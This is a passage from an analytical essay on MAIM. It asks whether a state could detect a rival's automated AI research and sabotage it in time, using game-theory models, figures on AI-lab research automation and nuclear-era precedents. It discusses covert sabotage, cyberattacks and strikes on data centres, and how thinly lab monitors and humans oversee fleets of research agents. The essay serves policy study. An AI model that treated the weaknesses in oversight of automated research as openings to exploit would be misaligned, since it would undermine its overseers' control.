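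*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by the former Obama administration official Jacob Stokes for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that performs at a human level on a wide variety of tasks. In passages quoted in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, Stokes considers sabotage by infiltration or cyberattack, which "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", and then bombing, which he calls the most dangerous option. These steps closely resemble the middle rungs of MAIM's ladder. The passages concern attacks on "the leading state's AGI systems", though the headline suggests a plan to stop China from reaching AGI. In that scenario, sabotage would come later than MAIM proposes, when the leader might already be using those systems to defend itself.

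*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, uses game theory to study the same rivalry. It begins with a one-off prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. For example, suppose each country gets 3 points if neither sabotages the other and 1 point if both do, while a country that sabotages alone gets 4 points and its victim gets none. Each country scores higher by sabotaging, whether or not the other does, so both end up with 1 point instead of 3. In Root's model, likewise, cooperation produces the most economic growth but mutual sabotage is the equilibrium.

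This is not the result MAIM is meant to produce. In a one-off game, neither country can make its sabotage depend on what the other has done, so both attack. Deterrence requires B to hold back as long as A does, and A to believe that B will. The ladder, the inspections and the talks between governments are attempts to create these conditions.

Mueller, one of the early critics, has since proposed an alternative with David Frelinger. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to prepare defences against whatever weapons its rivals develop with AI. The aim is to survive a rival's advances without having to stop them, not to win the race or slow it down. A more resilient AI industry would be harder to sabotage, so the United States could not follow this advice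 fully and still keep its projects as vulnerable as MAIM requires.

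## Whether automated research can serve as the trigger for sabotage

Under MAIM, B holds back until A's project becomes dangerous and then stops it in time. In a social media post that David Abecassis quotes in his essay for MIRI, Dan Hendrycks gives "a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research" as an example of a red line that might mark that point. He thinks such a recursion would probably take months, and that rivals could see it and disrupt it.

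### The timing condition

B has to detect that A has automated its research, decide what to do, and then do it. Automated research can serve as a trigger only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time from the start of automated research to a decisive lead

Suppose B needs four months: two to notice the change and confirm it, one to decide, and one to carry out an attack. If A needs ten months to gain a decisive lead, the attack comes six months before A gains it. In the earlier example with r = 2, where A's doublings take about ten months in total, A's software would be 2.7 times as efficient by the time of the attack as on the day A automated its research. If A needs only three weeks, the attack comes more than three months too late.

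For A to follow the same curve in three weeks, its software would have to double in the first six days. Davidson and Houlden's range for the initial speedup includes that rate, but on their median path the first doubling takes 11 days and later ones eventually take longer. A three-week recursion would therefore require both a very fast start and higher returns to research than their central estimate. Even then, B might be able to act while A built the weapons its systems had designed.

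The escalation ladder slows B's response. Abecassis points out that B may have to try the lower rungs just to learn whether they work. If B spends six weeks discovering that covert sabotage has failed and another six discovering that a cyberattack has failed too, a successful strike would land after seven months instead of four. With r = 2, A's software would be ten times as efficient by then, so A could do as much AI work on a tenth of its chips as it did on all of them at the start.

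B can respond faster by preparing attacks and agreeing in advance when to use them. It could even let sabotage begin automatically, a possibility Jason Ross Arnold mentions in his AI Frontiers critique of MAIM. But a faster response leaves B less time to discover that an alarm is false.

### A red line at the last moment

Abecassis sets three conditions for a red line that can deter. The party being deterred must be unable to do the dangerous thing without crossing the line, and the party deterring it must be able to monitor the line and to communicate it clearly. He considers the lack of such a line the main weakness of MAIM.

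His first complaint is that B would be responding "as late in the game as one could possibly react". Before the line, AI systems write software on their own, which everyone accepts. Not far past it, the same systems might produce a cyberweapon that can disable a nuclear arsenal. B would need very precise monitoring and a very quick response to act between the two.

How long B can wait before attacking depends on the pace of the recursion. If the recursion takes ten months, B has time for one attack and perhaps a second. But B cannot know the pace when the recursion begins, and a fast recursion may be over by the time B has measured the first few doublings.

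Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion takes months to years to reach superintelligence, which would give rivals "plenty of time" to disrupt it. They don't say which projections. Davidson and Houlden's model broadly supports them, since software is still improving at the end of the first year in its median path. A government that relied on the typical projection would be unprepared for the fast cases, which it has most reason to fear.

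B could instead draw the line at the ability to automate research, before A uses it. Abecassis sees several problems with this. AI systems improve at many things together, so a company trying to build a better programming model will probably also build a better AI researcher. Developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be, even at a single skill such as finding security flaws. They can also make a finished model much more capable with further training or better software around it, so a test of A's model in March may be a poor guide to what it can do in June. A's own engineers face these uncertainties, and so do foreign spies who have to interpret those engineers' opinions.

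### Crossing the line in small steps

Strategists use the term "salami slicing" for a series of moves that are each too small to justify a response but together achieve what the opponent wanted to prevent. Abecassis expects this problem with automated research because AI systems will probably speed up researchers' work gradually. Delaney thinks the United States might use salami slicing deliberately, adding chips and enlarging its training runs in small steps so that China never sees a sudden change.

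If A's systems do 60 percent of its research without human help in January and the share rises by 4 points a month, they will do all of it by November. B would find it hard to explain why it went to war over the step from 80 to 84 percent but not over the step before. Waiting for 100 percent would not solve the problem, because A could keep a few people to approve what its systems had already decided and deny that it had reached 100 percent.

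Hendrycks and Khoja think that vague threats can deter. They point out that many laws constrain people despite depending on words such as "reasonable", and they consider tax law, which avoids such words, unusually fragile. They accept, however, that a threat triggered by something as empty as "AGI" would not affect a rival's expectations. In Delaney's example, NATO has not said exactly what a Russian jet or drone must do before a member country shoots it down, but Russia would probably be more aggressive if it knew that NATO would never respond.

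Vagueness helps against salami slicing. If B announces that it will attack at 90 percent, A can safely go to 89. If B says only that it will not tolerate much more, A can't know which step will provoke B. B can also use minor sabotage to show that A has gone too far, and Delaney thinks this would leave time to negotiate before a larger conflict.

The comparison with aircraft fails because a pilot usually knows when he has entered another country's airspace, whereas a company that hands its AI systems a little more work each month may never make a decision that its government would recognise as a provocation. Delaney notes that private companies make many of the key decisions about AI in the United States, though he expects the government to take a more active role if China starts attacking. Until the government does, a vague threat would restrain American companies only if officials knew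 how close the companies were to provoking China and were willing to stop them.

### What a rival can see

Arnold, in AI Frontiers, doubts that either country could follow the other's progress well enough. Chips, data centres and computing power are the easiest things to observe, but he thinks they are unreliable guides to capability. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with its R1 model, built with much less money and infrastructure than leading American models. DeepSeek credited better algorithms, which satellites cannot detect. An automated project would also make much of its progress in software, so its data centres might look the same from outside before and after it reached the threshold for sabotage.

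Spies would also have many places to watch. Arnold counts at least a dozen American organisations developing frontier models, some of them at several sites. Chinese companies reveal something about their capabilities by publishing open models, but he thinks foreigners would find the companies harder to infiltrate. Either country could also spread false information to make its projects look less advanced.

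The result could be a false alarm or a missed one. In Arnold's example of a false alarm, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and prepares to sabotage a project that turns out to be a national cloud-computing service. In his example of a missed alarm, American spies overlook a powerful new model design, and China builds superintelligence first.

B can reduce one kind of mistake only by making the other more likely or by taking more time. Suppose its analysts assess A's project every month, and each assessment has a 5 percent chance of wrongly concluding that a recursion has begun. Over three years, the chance of at least one false alarm is 84 percent. If B acts only after two alarms in a row, and one month's mistake does not make the next more likely, the chance falls to about 8 percent. Waiting for the second alarm takes another month, which leaves B time to act in a ten-month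 recursion but not in one that takes three weeks.

Hendrycks and Khoja object that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right that MAIM did not create the problem. But a policy of sabotaging a rival at a particular moment depends on knowing when that moment has come. Frelinger and Mueller's policy of surviving a rival's advances depends on this much less.

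### Inspections and the circularity objection

Inspectors could tell B much more than spies could. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because B would be threatening to respond to a violation that it could not detect until the threat had already won it inspections. He suggests that B would instead have to threaten targets other than suspicious AI projects, perhaps ones unrelated to AI. He thinks this would be unprecedented and that states would resist it as blackmail. B would also have to examine very carefully whatever A showed it under such pressure.

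This is not entirely circular, since B can base its first threats on what its spies already know. B could also learn something from a refusal, which Hendrycks and Khoja would treat as a sign of hostility. How much it learns depends on how often states with harmless projects refuse too. Suppose B thinks there is a 20 percent chance that A is secretly running a recursion, and assumes that a state with such a secret always refuses inspection. If half of the states with harmless projects also refuse, to protect their commercial or military secrets, a refusal raises B's estimate only to 33 percent. If one in ten refuses, it rises to 71 percent.

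Threats could therefore give B useful information if inspections revealed so little that innocent states had no reason to refuse them. The proposed AI inspectors, which would report only whether a project complied, are meant to meet this condition. Until such methods work, B can learn little from a refusal.

Anthropic's dealings with METR show how hard it is to prove a research speedup without revealing secrets. Anthropic let the evaluators in voluntarily, and they were not working for a rival, but it still redacted most of their best evidence. According to ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish said that revealing exactly what was driving the speedup would be commercially damaging and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Arnold makes the same point about espionage between states, where an agent who learns how far a rival has come may also learn how to catch up.

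### Too fast and too slow

Sabotage requires a pace of progress between the two extremes that Delaney describes, slow enough for B to notice the recursion and fast enough to put A decisively ahead. The growth equation gives a rough sense of how wide this range is. The table uses r = 2 for both projects and stretches or shortens the whole curve to vary the pace. It assumes that B automates six months after A, has the same number of chips, learns nothing from A and still needs four months to respond. It also assumes that software can become at most 1,000 times as efficient as it was at the start.

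| Length of the recursion | When B's attack lands | A's advantage over B when A reaches the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | More than 3 months too late | 1,000-fold |
| 10 months | 6 months before the end | 380-fold |
| 2 years | 20 months before the end | 80-fold |
| 5 years | 56 months before the end | 17-fold |

The middle range is fairly wide if r is 2. A two-year recursion gives B plenty of time and still puts A far ahead. The gap is still large after five years, although B would have had much longer to steal or copy A's methods. If r is 1, A's advantage would never exceed fourfold in the earlier example, and B would have less reason to attack however fast the recursion ran.

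The table assumes that B always takes four months, but B may need longer to recognise a slow recursion. If B waits until A's software has doubled in efficiency, the wait is about three months in the ten-month case and almost a year and a half in the five-year case. B still has time to act in the slower case, because the wait takes up about the same share of the available time in both.

B also has to understand what it sees. Delaney notes that spies can follow a current project much more easily than anyone can predict the effects of an unprecedented technology. He adds that influential people in China seem more doubtful than their American counterparts that language models will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong and stay doubtful, China could have accurate reports of an American recursion and not see why it mattered. American experts disagree too. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report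 on a July 2025 workshop at a Georgetown University research centre, says some see AI-assisted research as a mundane extension of existing software tools, but it describes automation as a potential source of "major strategic surprise".

### Could anyone have dated a crossing in 2026?

In 2026, the leading American AI companies published unusually detailed figures about their own research, which gave outsiders a better chance of judging how close the companies were to the threshold.

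Anthropic uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI does nothing, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads" by completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the areas Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

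Outsiders have reason to treat these figures cautiously, because Anthropic's own models made the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the company plans to keep publishing the figures to narrow the gap between what AI developers know and what the public knows. It also plans to bring in outside evaluators to check key measurements.

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI claimed to have reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. People still chose the priorities, judged the results and decided which systems to scale up. Over the previous six months, researchers had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level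 planning remained a tiny part of what the agents produced, and OpenAI called its measurements preliminary.

Neither company had automated its research in the sense used here, but an observer with a slightly different definition could have concluded that it had. Hendrycks's example of a red line is a fleet of thousands of AIs, and Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day its researchers worked, whereas before June they had worked less in total than people had. On both measures, AI systems already outnumbered the people. Human supervision kept the companies on the permitted side of the line, and it is much harder to observe than the number of agents or the computing power they use.

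It also isn't obvious how much supervision is enough. Anthropic's automatic monitors analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August. They flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passed about 50 of the most serious cases to people. Researchers also see some of their agents' work, so these 50 cases are only part of human oversight. Still, an analyst in Beijing could reasonably ask whether people who review so little are directing the research. OpenAI's next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, is also meant to work under human supervision, so on paper the company could achieve it without crossing the line.

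Outsiders also learned about these changes late.

| Change | When it happened | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents overtook its researchers in working time | Between June and mid-August 2026 | 6 September 2026 |
| Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research | August 2026 | 17 September 2026 |
| Anthropic's models began improving about twice as fast | After October 2025 | 5 November 2026 |

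The last row, the speed of progress, matters most to a rival and has the longest delay. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that even with 11 weeks of inside access, METR gave a wide range of 1.3 to 3 times the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. METR also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow. A delay of about a year would be longer than the entire ten-month recursion.

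Anthropic's safety reports gave outsiders little help. METR (2026) reviewed the February 2026 report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR criticised the report's employee survey for its small sample and for the way Anthropic framed the questions. It also said that the argument overlooked how much AI might speed up research before full automation. According to ETV Bharat, METR compared the public version of Anthropic's August report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

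Better measurements might make automated research more workable as a trigger for sabotage. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) notes that most existing data come from tests of what AI systems can do, which may not show how much research companies have automated. It proposes tracking other signs, such as the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of staff. A company could report this share without revealing its methods, but a foreign government would still have to trust the figure.

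An intelligence service would not have to wait for publication. Delaney thinks American companies probably lack the security to keep China from following their technical work, and a spy who could read Anthropic's internal messages could have built a similar index much sooner. Even a spy with perfect access, however, would have reported 26 percent, with no agreement at home or abroad about how to respond to that figure. B can shorten its detection time by spying, but it still has to choose a threshold on a continuous scale, and the 2026 figures have no natural cutoff.

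### Where else the line could go

AI safety researchers have tried to define more useful thresholds. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, an international group of scientists proposed that no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, point out that nobody has settled what counts as meaningful approval. They define two thresholds, drawing on a workshop with 20 participants. The group included researchers from Chinese universities and laboratories as well as Western organisations, so its definitions could be a starting point for talks between rivals.

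A company reaches Threshold One when losing its AI agents would reduce its productivity more than losing half of its software engineers and researchers. If losing half the staff halves output, this happens once agents more than double what the staff produce. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported would put the company past Threshold One by the spring of 2026, but METR's figure for the company's overall pace would put it still slightly short in October.

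Threshold Two comes closer to what B fears. A company reaches it when AI agents could quickly improve to catastrophic capabilities, for example within a year. They would have to do so with less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training, and with help from at most a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. Clymer and colleagues define catastrophic capabilities as the ability to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. Because the threshold describes what agents could do, a company might cross it while people still ran all its research. Clymer and colleagues propose no specific measurement for it, because nobody can be sure whether a rising trend will continue. They add that AI may never reach it.

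They call their thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action". The thresholds are meant to get companies to prepare early, since most of the safety measures take more than two years to put in place. A vague threshold is good enough for that, because preparing too soon only wastes some money. It is a poor trigger for sabotage, because a state that attacks too soon may start a war.

Their advice would also make B's task harder. They want companies to tell their own governments about catastrophic risks and to protect their software from the best-resourced attackers. Both measures would reduce the danger of theft or an accident, but better security would also keep out foreign spies, so Delaney suggests that people who favour MAIM should oppose the strictest level of security. Governments therefore have to choose between protecting dangerous models and letting rivals see them, unless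 inspections can replace spying.

Abecassis proposes drawing the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centres. Factories and data centres are much easier to find than a change in how researchers work, and B would not need to know how many decisions people made or what a new model could do. In Arnold's example of stockpiled chips, B would no longer have to guess whether they were for superintelligence or a cloud service, because the stockpile itself would break the rule. B would also have far more time, because A would have to build its data centres before it could automate anything in them.

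OpenAI's experience in August 2026 gives another reason to limit computing power instead of particular models. The company restricted work on its Astra model after finding signs that it might have critical cyber capabilities. In the training work that OpenAI analysed, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent the following week, but researchers moved about 85 percent of the freed computing power to other models. Similarly, if a rival made A stop one dangerous project, A might move its chips to another.

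A limit on large data centres would stop much more than automated research. Abecassis acknowledges that it would delay some benefits of advanced AI, and he describes its aim as preventing the development of advanced AI altogether. Hendrycks and colleagues want to let countries keep developing and using AI while deterring only destabilising projects. The limit would remove that distinction, because the same chips can train a medical model, answer customers' questions or run automated researchers, and countries would have to give up the other uses to be sure of stopping the research.

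The line may also come too late to serve as an early trigger. Leading companies already have the data centres needed to develop frontier models, so a strict limit would require them to shut some down. A limit just above what they own now would be easier to accept, but it might not stop a project from speeding up on the chips it already has, just as a late blockade of chip supplies might not. Better algorithms would weaken even a strict limit over time, as DeepSeek's R1 suggests.

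B would also have to convince A that it would fight over a building. Rendall and colleagues found such threats hard to believe until an intelligence explosion was evident, and a chip limit would apply years earlier. Abecassis himself asks why states have not already gone beyond export controls and used threats or sabotage to stop AI progress, but he leaves the question for future research.

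## Whether a closing window brings restraint or attack

Abecassis asks why states have not yet used force against AI projects. The answer depends partly on how states behave when they expect to fall behind. Scholars of international relations call an attack preventive if the attacker acts now because it expects the balance of power to shift against it later, and preemptive if the attacker thinks its enemy is about to strike. If B sabotaged A's project to avoid falling behind, the attack would be preventive, since A might have no plan to attack anyone.

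### Why a rising state cannot promise restraint

War is costly for both sides, so two states that roughly agree on how a war would end could do better by accepting that result without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gives the commitment problem as one reason they sometimes fight anyway. Suppose A will be much stronger than B next year. A can offer B generous terms now and promise to keep to them, but B knows that A will be able to demand more next year. Expecting to accept a much worse peace once A is stronger is enough to make B prefer war today, even if B doesn't expect an invasion.

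A decisive lead in AI would make the problem especially hard to solve. Delaney finds it difficult to imagine anything the United States could say or do before gaining such a lead that would bind it afterwards, because the usual forms of international pressure would no longer work on it.

A two-period model gives a rough idea of how much B's position has to worsen before it attacks. Suppose everything the two states dispute is worth 1 to B in the first period and w in the second, where w is larger if the second period is longer or if B cares more about the future. If B attacks in the first period, it wins everything in both periods with probability p and otherwise gets nothing. War reduces B's payoff by c whether it wins or loses. If B waits, its chance of winning falls by Δ (delta), and the two states then divide what they dispute according to their strength, which leaves B with a share of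 p − Δ.

value of attacking now = p(1 + w) − c

value of waiting, if A gives B everything in the first period = 1 + w(p − Δ)

B attacks if the first value is larger, which simplifies to

w × Δ > 1 − p + c

The left side is what B loses later by waiting. The right side is what B gives up by fighting now instead of getting everything for certain in the first period and avoiding the cost of war.

Suppose B has an even chance of winning now (p = 0.5), war costs it 0.2, and A's rise will cut its chance to 5 percent (Δ = 0.45). The right side is then 0.7, so B attacks if w is above about 1.56. If A's rise takes a year and B values every later year as much as this one, B attacks if it looks more than about 19 months beyond that year. It attacks even if A offers it everything during the year, because A can't reliably promise it anything afterwards.

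Fearon's own model has no last period. Each period counts δ times as much as the one before, and the declining state attacks if

δ × p₂ − p₁ > c × (1 − δ)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning before and after the shift. With the same numbers, δ has to be above about 0.57, which corresponds to a w of 1.3. Fearon's threshold is lower because his rising state drives a harder bargain. Once it is stronger, it offers its rival only just enough to keep it from fighting, so the rival gets less than its strength alone would suggest. The two-period version therefore slightly understates the temptation to attack.

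Robert Powell generalised the result in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power between one chance to bargain and the next is larger than what the states save by not fighting. A slow shift is therefore less dangerous than a fast one of the same size. If B's chance of winning fell from 50 to 5 percent in three equal steps, A could make a new offer before each step, and B would attack before the first step only if w were above 4.67. The pace of automated research therefore affects B's decision as well as its chance of reacting in time.

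The other quantities matter just as much.

| Situation | B attacks if w is above |
|---|---|
| The example above | 1.56 |
| A offers nothing extra, so B has only its half in the first period | 0.44 |
| War costs B 5 instead of 0.2 | 12.2 |
| B's chance of winning falls only from 50 to 45 percent | 14 |
| B's chance of winning falls from 90 to 45 percent | 0.67 |

A war between nuclear powers belongs in the third row or beyond. A cost of 5 means B would lose five times what everything in dispute is worth in the first period, and B would accept that loss only if it looked more than 12 years ahead.

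Unlike war, successful sabotage only keeps B's share from falling. The condition stays the same except that B multiplies Δ by the chance that the sabotage works, and c includes the risk that A retaliates. With a 60 percent chance of success, w has to be above 2.6 instead of 1.56. If the sabotage only delays A, B's benefit lasts only as long as the delay.

### RAND's study of preventive attack

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), a RAND working paper, applies this line of research to AGI. *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, quotes the paper's four variables: the kind of shift leaders expect, how well preventive action would work, what it would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The first three correspond to the quantities in the model. The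 fourth concerns what A would do with its strength. If B thinks there is an even chance that A would leave it alone, B's expected loss halves, and with a 60 percent chance of successful sabotage, w has to be above 5.2.

Burdette and Demelash count both armed attack and excessive demands by a stronger rival as conflict. Delaney gives one reason A might make fewer demands than B fears. With a decisive advantage, A would almost certainly win, but winning could still be expensive. For example, a confrontation with China might draw resources away from an explosively growing US economy, and the United States would lose the gains from trade.

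They conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms. The danger grows if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and it is greatest if they also expect the change to be fast and the first country's lead to last. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a country that is behind may feel it has time to catch up.

The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps a finding that fits poorly with most writing on sabotage. It analyses three scenarios and rates a preventive attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI as more likely than one to prevent a monopoly, which would make A the attacker.

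The last row of the table suggests why. A state with a 90 percent chance of winning has little to gain from concessions, since it can expect to take nearly everything by force. If its rival is catching up, its window for attack is closing. The simulations of software progress described earlier produce this situation. A's lead becomes enormous, then shrinks as A approaches the limits of its software. A would have the best tools for sabotage when it had the most reason to fear losing its advantage. B's nuclear weapons would still make an open attack very dangerous, so this finding applies mostly to covert sabotage or to rivals without a secure nuclear arsenal.

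Clark infers from the paper that if leaders become more likely to attack as they come to believe in powerful AI, informing them about it could make war more likely. He calls this a trap for people who work on AI policy, and advocates of MAIM face it too. Delaney lists raising China's awareness of the risks as a sensible policy for people who want MAIM to work, because China will not threaten a project that it does not fear, but that awareness could also persuade China that it has to attack.

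### Whether AI would shift the balance far enough

In a chapter on AGI and nuclear deterrence in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, Fearon has since argued that AGI will not let one nuclear power conquer another. If he is right, the shift in power between nuclear-armed rivals is too small to justify a preventive attack.

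Fearon's argument starts with how nuclear weapons changed war. Until 1945, a state had to defeat its enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities, so the larger economy and army usually won. Fearon compares those wars to wrestling matches, and a war between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear destruction. The side that cares more can outbid the stronger one. North Korea has 2 percent of China's population and a tiny economy, but nobody can safely invade it. AGI could make the American economy many times larger without making such an invasion safe.

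A state could escape this condition only by destroying nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once or stopping nearly all of them from arriving. Fearon, like Delaney, points out that nobody could test a strike that destroyed the weapons in advance. He adds that even a very intelligent system could not reliably estimate the strike's chance of success, since thousands of steps would have to succeed together and the system would have no data from real attempts. A state that feared a perfect missile shield could send weapons by other routes. Russia, worried about American missile defences, has already worked on a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon, and Fearon thinks a desperate state might smuggle small bombs into its rival's territory beforehand.

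Fearon also objects to how people argue about superintelligence. If it can do anything the laws of physics permit, he argues, then no defence is possible and the only rational policy is to destroy all such research everywhere, immediately. Racing to build it first would make no sense either, because nobody could trust even their own government with that much power. He prefers to ask what a superintelligence could not do, such as predict a coin toss that a general makes in private to choose where to attack.

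Fearon's case is strongest on conquest. B might still lose much of its influence, its markets or its ability to protect its allies, and Fearon accepts that a country with better AI might seize minor territory from a nuclear power. He also says he has no considered view on AI systems that act against everyone, so his argument does not remove B's other reason to interfere, the fear that A will lose control of its AI. He concedes that if AI made nuclear forces look vulnerable, the steps states took to protect them could themselves be dangerous.

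Leaders may act on a mistaken view of the balance of power. In the same collection, Karl Mueller argues that decision-makers' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than its real capabilities. A state could attack to prevent a disarming strike that was never possible. Beliefs could also lead to restraint. Mueller suggests that China might happily let the United States reach AGI first and then copy the results, expecting to put them to better use. It would then want to spy on American projects and would gain nothing by sabotaging them. Its leaders might also doubt that the American government could control a system built by a private company.

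### Two windows that closed without an attack

Hendrycks and colleagues give two nuclear-era examples in which governments saw a rival about to acquire a powerful weapon and held back.

From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. Bertrand Russell argued during those years that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war, and fight if necessary, to make it accept international control of atomic energy before it had the bomb. The American government did not try this. It had only about 50 bombs in 1948, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe in response to an attack. American officials also thought they had more time. In July 1949, a month before the first Soviet test, the CIA considered mid-1953 the most likely date for it.

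President Kennedy was deeply worried about China's nuclear programme. In July 1963, he asked Averell Harriman, his negotiator at the test ban talks in Moscow, to find out whether the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would act against it or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. American officials also studied air strikes and covert sabotage. In 1964, a State Department study concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the political costs and military risks of an attack. Strikes would probably delay the programme by only a few years, and the Americans could not be sure they had found all of its facilities. That September, President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked strike. China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

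The inequality helps explain both decisions. Washington expected a Chinese bomb to cause only a small shift, doubted that an attack would work, and feared how the Soviet Union might respond. In the late 1940s the expected shift was much larger, but war would have been enormously costly, and the American estimate of the time remaining was wrong by about four years. Values, which the inequality leaves out, also mattered. In 1950 Truman called preventive war a weapon of dictators.

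States have carried out preventive attacks when the target was less able to retaliate. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and one in Syria in 2007, and Iran was attacked in 2025. None of the three countries had nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union considered striking China's nuclear facilities in 1969, after fighting on their border, but it did not attack China, which already had a few bombs.

Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 is the most worrying exception. Mueller cites it as a case in which strategic desperation led a state into a disastrous war, and he finds it plausible that Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in the race to AGI could feel similarly desperate. The United States was much stronger than Japan, but it had cut off most of Japan's oil, so Japan expected to grow weaker every month. The second row of the table covers this kind of policy, in which A offers B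 nothing while B's position gets worse, and B attacks at a much lower threshold.

These cases are only a rough guide to the sabotage of an AI project. A cyberattack costs much less than bombing a reactor and may leave the victim unsure who was responsible. The expected shift in power could also be larger than the one feared from a Chinese bomb in 1964. These differences make an attack more tempting than the record suggests. But B would be trying to stop a company's research, which is much harder to see as a threat than a bomb, and a rival with a secure nuclear arsenal has less to fear.

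### How likely sabotage is

Delaney's estimate multiplies the probabilities he assigns to three steps: China expects near-total disempowerment (70 percent), its attacks delay American AI development by at least six months (60 percent), and the United States backs down (60 percent). By disempowerment he means the Communist Party losing power or China no longer being a great power.

The result, about 25 percent, is his estimate of the chance that the standoff described by MAIM would slow AI development by at least six months. His estimate of the chance of effective attacks is higher, at 42 percent. The 17-point difference is the chance that China does serious damage and the United States refuses to back down, which is the path most likely to end in a major war. Attacks that failed or caused shorter delays would add to the 42 percent.

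Delaney's second step counts only delays that attacks cause, so it leaves out successful deterrence, in which the threat of sabotage persuades the United States to slow down and China does not have to attack. He also treats the steps as largely independent, although he notes that China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to escalate. A reader who thinks American leaders would respond fiercely should therefore lower the second figure as well as the third.

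Delaney's 42 percent seems to contradict Burdette and Demelash's finding that war is unlikely. Part of the difference is that Delaney counts cyberattacks, cut cables and assassinations, most of which would fall short of war. He also bases his figures on the assumption that the United States is on course to build superintelligence alone, whereas Burdette and Demelash consider several ways events could unfold.

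In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND writes that neither the Chinese nor the American government currently expects a sudden defeat. Most reports on official Chinese thinking, he says, describe a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. American officials and company leaders assume that they are ahead and will stay there. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no single moment gives one side complete dominance. But he accepts that if a clear threshold appeared, it could change how both governments see the race.

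People who play out the race in exercises behave less calmly. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that in one such game, governments that fall behind sometimes use military action to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI, and that the game's developers say this concern has grown. Players know the game is about AI transforming the world, which makes them more like the convinced leaders Burdette and Demelash worry about than like most real officials. They also don't have to live with the consequences of a war.

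### Whether threats of sabotage make things worse

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) argues that MAIM would not deter A and would make the race more dangerous. As discussed earlier, the paper holds that A loses about as much by stopping as by being sabotaged, which is why the threat may fail.

Mazarr adds that A has a reason to hurry, because reaching superintelligence before B attacks may let it prevent the attack. Both sides would watch each other "with an intensity verging on paranoia" and be ready to attack on unclear evidence, which he and his colleagues call a hair-trigger balance of terror. He also thinks MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards, because nuclear peace depended on making a first strike pointless.

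Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence, not from MAIM. They argue that a state about to lose its security has a motive to attack whether or not anyone has written a doctrine about it, and that MAIM at least gives both sides a chance to see the danger and avoid it. The commitment problem supports the first part of this reply, because the inequality does not depend on a doctrine. A government that had never heard of MAIM could still reach the same conclusion about a rival's lead.

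The doctrine could nevertheless lower the threshold for attacking. Delaney points out that governments already accept cyberattacks as fairly normal, while missile strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects are far outside the accepted rules. If leaders came to see such strikes as a legitimate answer to an intelligence recursion, they would expect milder consequences for launching them. MAIM reduces the danger only if A responds to the greater threat of attack by slowing down. If A continues anyway, B is left with a prepared attack, a public promise to carry it out and little time to check whether its alarm is justified.

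A could try to deter B by threatening to sabotage B's project in return, but Mueller doubts that this would work on a state that is losing. B might accept the loss of its own project in exchange for damaging A's more valuable one. A would have to threaten something B values more than its AI projects, and that threat is harder to believe when B's attack is small or its source is unclear.

### Assurances and resilience

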